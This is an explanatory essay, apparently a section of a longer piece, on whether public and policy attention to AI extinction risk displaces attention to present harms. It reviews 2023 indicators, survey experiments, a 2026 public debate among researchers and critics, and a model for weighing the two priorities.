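A newspaper might print ten stories a month about AI, two on extinction and eight on present harms. If it starts printing six on extinction and the total stays at ten, only four on present harms remain. If the total instead rises to 16, present harms get ten stories, and $k$ is 1.5 because the total grew by six while stories on extinction grew by four. The share on present harms still falls from 80% to about 63%, so an editor who counted stories and a campaigner who looked at shares could disagree about whether present harms had lost attention. The six additional stories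 also have to replace something, perhaps coverage of schools or the climate.

The value of $k$ probably varies a lot. Worry is barely scarce, since a parent can worry about chatbots and extinction on the same evening. A newspaper can add pages if readers want them, but a legislature's time is much closer to fixed.

### What happened in 2023

In late 2023, Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and placed himself closer to the safety camp, looked for signs that the extinction warnings of that spring had drawn attention from present harms, and found few. President Biden's October executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Google searches for prominent AI ethics researchers and organisations held steady or rose, and several of those researchers gained Twitter followers faster than before. The Ford and MacArthur foundations made major grants to groups such as Buolamwini's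 Algorithmic Justice League, and ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms, though they gave no timetable.

He also estimated how search interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much interest normally varies) in interest in existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 in interest in the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in interest in copyright. For most topics, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero.

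The best evidence that a focus on extinction risk draws attention from present harms is the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction. The organisers said that other international and national bodies were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. That may well be true, but a critic could fairly reply that those bodies' work did not get the attention that a summit brings.

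Häggström takes these indicators as evidence of a substantial net gain for AI ethics during 2023, but warns that too much else was happening to establish the cause. ChatGPT had made nearly every question about AI more prominent. Foundations also take months to approve grants, so they may have decided on some of the funding before the warnings. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

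### Experiments on the public

Experiments can test cause and effect because researchers decide who sees the warnings. Häggström describes a 2023 experiment by Friedrich, which found that people who first read about AI safety concerns were more supportive of addressing problems in AI ethics. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report a much larger test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

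Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI, except for a control group, which saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines and introductions would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were in the next ten years, and how significant they would be.

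The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction complaint is right, ratings of present harms should have fallen at the same time. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group. Because Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, it gives adjusted P values, which correct for the higher chance of a fluke. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

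| Rating of present harms | First or second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (P below 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

One result supports the complaint. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not recur in the third study, which had 4,800 participants instead of 3,000. The simple average of the two results is a fall of less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The other changes are all increases, though only one is statistically significant. Participants in every group also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

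This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines. By 2024 most participants, including those in the control group, had presumably already seen extinction warnings in the news. If that earlier coverage had distracted them from present harms, both groups would have been equally distracted and the experiment would have found no difference.

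Participants also didn't have to choose between the two dangers, since they could rate both a ten. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes worded the finding carefully, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) made people choose between messages about different AI risks. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each question showed four random messages, and respondents picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Everyone answered 15 questions, so each message appeared about 3,500 times.

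Jobs ranked first among the themes and children second. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth. The ranking is less reliable than the number of respondents suggests, because three messages are a small sample for each theme. For example, one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the overall result for mental health.

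Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign groups and a campaign agency, and they want stronger policies against AI risks, including extinction. They advise campaigning on jobs and children rather than extinction, which is almost the reverse of the complaint that extinction risk distracts from present harms. People worried about extinction would draw attention to present harms because their own subject attracts too little. Critics might not welcome such allies, and could reasonably ask whether the campaigners would still care about jobs once they had the safety laws they wanted.

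The message test measured what moves people to act, not whether one concern displaces another. Grunewald's grants cover only a small part of the money. None of these studies tracked how legislators divide their time, government research budgets, or where graduate students chose to work, which are the areas where the total supply of time, money or people is most likely to be fixed. A researcher could count hearing days and grants by subject before and after a burst of extinction coverage, but would still have to estimate what would have happened without it.

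### The debate of September 2026

Extinction messages did poorly in 2025, but one spread very widely a year later. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning, wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Fortune (2026), the post soon had over 150 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views.

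Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reported that more members of Congress wanted new rules.

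So the warnings clearly reached legislators, but calls for new rules don't show what legislators neglected as a result. Eight states sued OpenAI the following month, largely over harm to children and other users. The lawsuits are only weak evidence that attention to extinction risk doesn't displace attention to present harms, since the states had probably been preparing their cases for months.

Concern about a present problem may have helped Coxon's warning to spread. Lichtenberg notes that American opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter of the year. By September, 77% of respondents in one survey were worried about higher electricity rates. Lennard sees an attempt to change the subject, while Lichtenberg sees an audience that already distrusted the industry. Both accounts fit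 the timing, but a successful diversion should have weakened opposition to data centres afterwards, which Lichtenberg's account does not predict.

Lichtenberg also mentions the "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein for a belief that seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of a warning's audience is little evidence of whether it is right. This applies to Coxon's warning and to earlier ones that reached fewer people.

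Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, answered Coxon two days later in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted his account of what people at the companies believe. But he thinks these people have little expertise outside their technical work, and that nobody has convincingly explained how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. The second objection applies to extinction but not to a permanent takeover that left people alive, though Marcus doesn't expect a takeover soon either.

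Marcus also thinks that extinction talk has made matters worse. In his view, a decade of it has mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more with every warning. This is a more serious charge than distraction, since it would apply even if attention to present harms had grown. It should also worry people who fear extinction, because their warnings would be attracting money to the race they want to stop. But investors had other reasons to buy into companies with fast-growing products, and Lennard notes that AI stocks fell during the September warnings. Marcus may be right about the early years, when there was less to sell, but he doesn't show how much of the investment was due to the warnings.

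### Displacement and priority

Calling extinction risk a distraction from present harms implies both that it draws attention away from them and that they deserve that attention more. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second. When an emergency department moves a doctor from a sprained ankle to a heart attack, the patient with the ankle waits longer, but nobody would call the heart attack a distraction.

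The two questions are connected, though. Suppose that an extra hour of a legislature's time on extinction risk does an amount of good $V_E$, and an hour on present harms does $V_P$. In the earlier model, the extra hour on extinction costs present harms $1-k$ hours, so it is worthwhile if

$$V_E > (1 - k)\,V_P$$

If the pool of attention is fixed, an hour on extinction risk is worthwhile only if it does more good than an hour on present harms. If each hour on extinction risk adds $k = 0.8$ hours to the pool, it has to do only a fifth as much. If $k$ is above 1, present harms gain time as well, and even an hour on extinction risk that did little good would be worthwhile. This leaves out any time taken from subjects other than AI. Marcus argues that $V_E$, the value of an hour on extinction risk, is negative, in which case even a growing pool might not justify the talk.

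$V_E$ depends heavily on how likely extinction is, which Häggström thinks matters even more than whether crowding out occurs. Whittaker has called the danger "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, money spent on preventing it is wasted even if no ethics researcher loses a grant. Hubinger puts the probability above 10%, which, if correct, is far too high to ignore and would justify some displacement of work on present harms. Grunewald, who wrote about distraction, came to think that people should argue about the size of the risks instead.

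This may also explain why the complaint comes mostly from one side. Häggström expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the AI ethics camp. Safety researchers mostly agree that bias and misinformation are real problems, but many of their critics don't think the same of an AI takeover, so these critics have much less reason to accept competition for attention.

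Price puts the burden of proof on anyone who would set extinction risk aside, but also recommends working on both kinds of risk together, partly because decisions about AI now may limit what people can do later. This is sensible advice for a large research programme or a government, but it is less help to a committee with one free day. The committee has to ask what each hearing would change, and the larger danger doesn't automatically take priority. A hearing that produced a rule like Detroit's on facial recognition could easily do more good than one where senators heard that AI might kill everyone and then did nothing. A hearing that led to outside checks on the next frontier model could do more good than either.

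Choosing which present harms to address can be just as contentious. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the view of Britain's House of Lords that apocalyptic concerns are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. But the paper argues that a focus on immediate harms does not adequately capture what AI could do to poorer countries either. If British legislators stopped discussing extinction, they would probably spend the time on British problems, which might not help people facing disinformation in Kenya.
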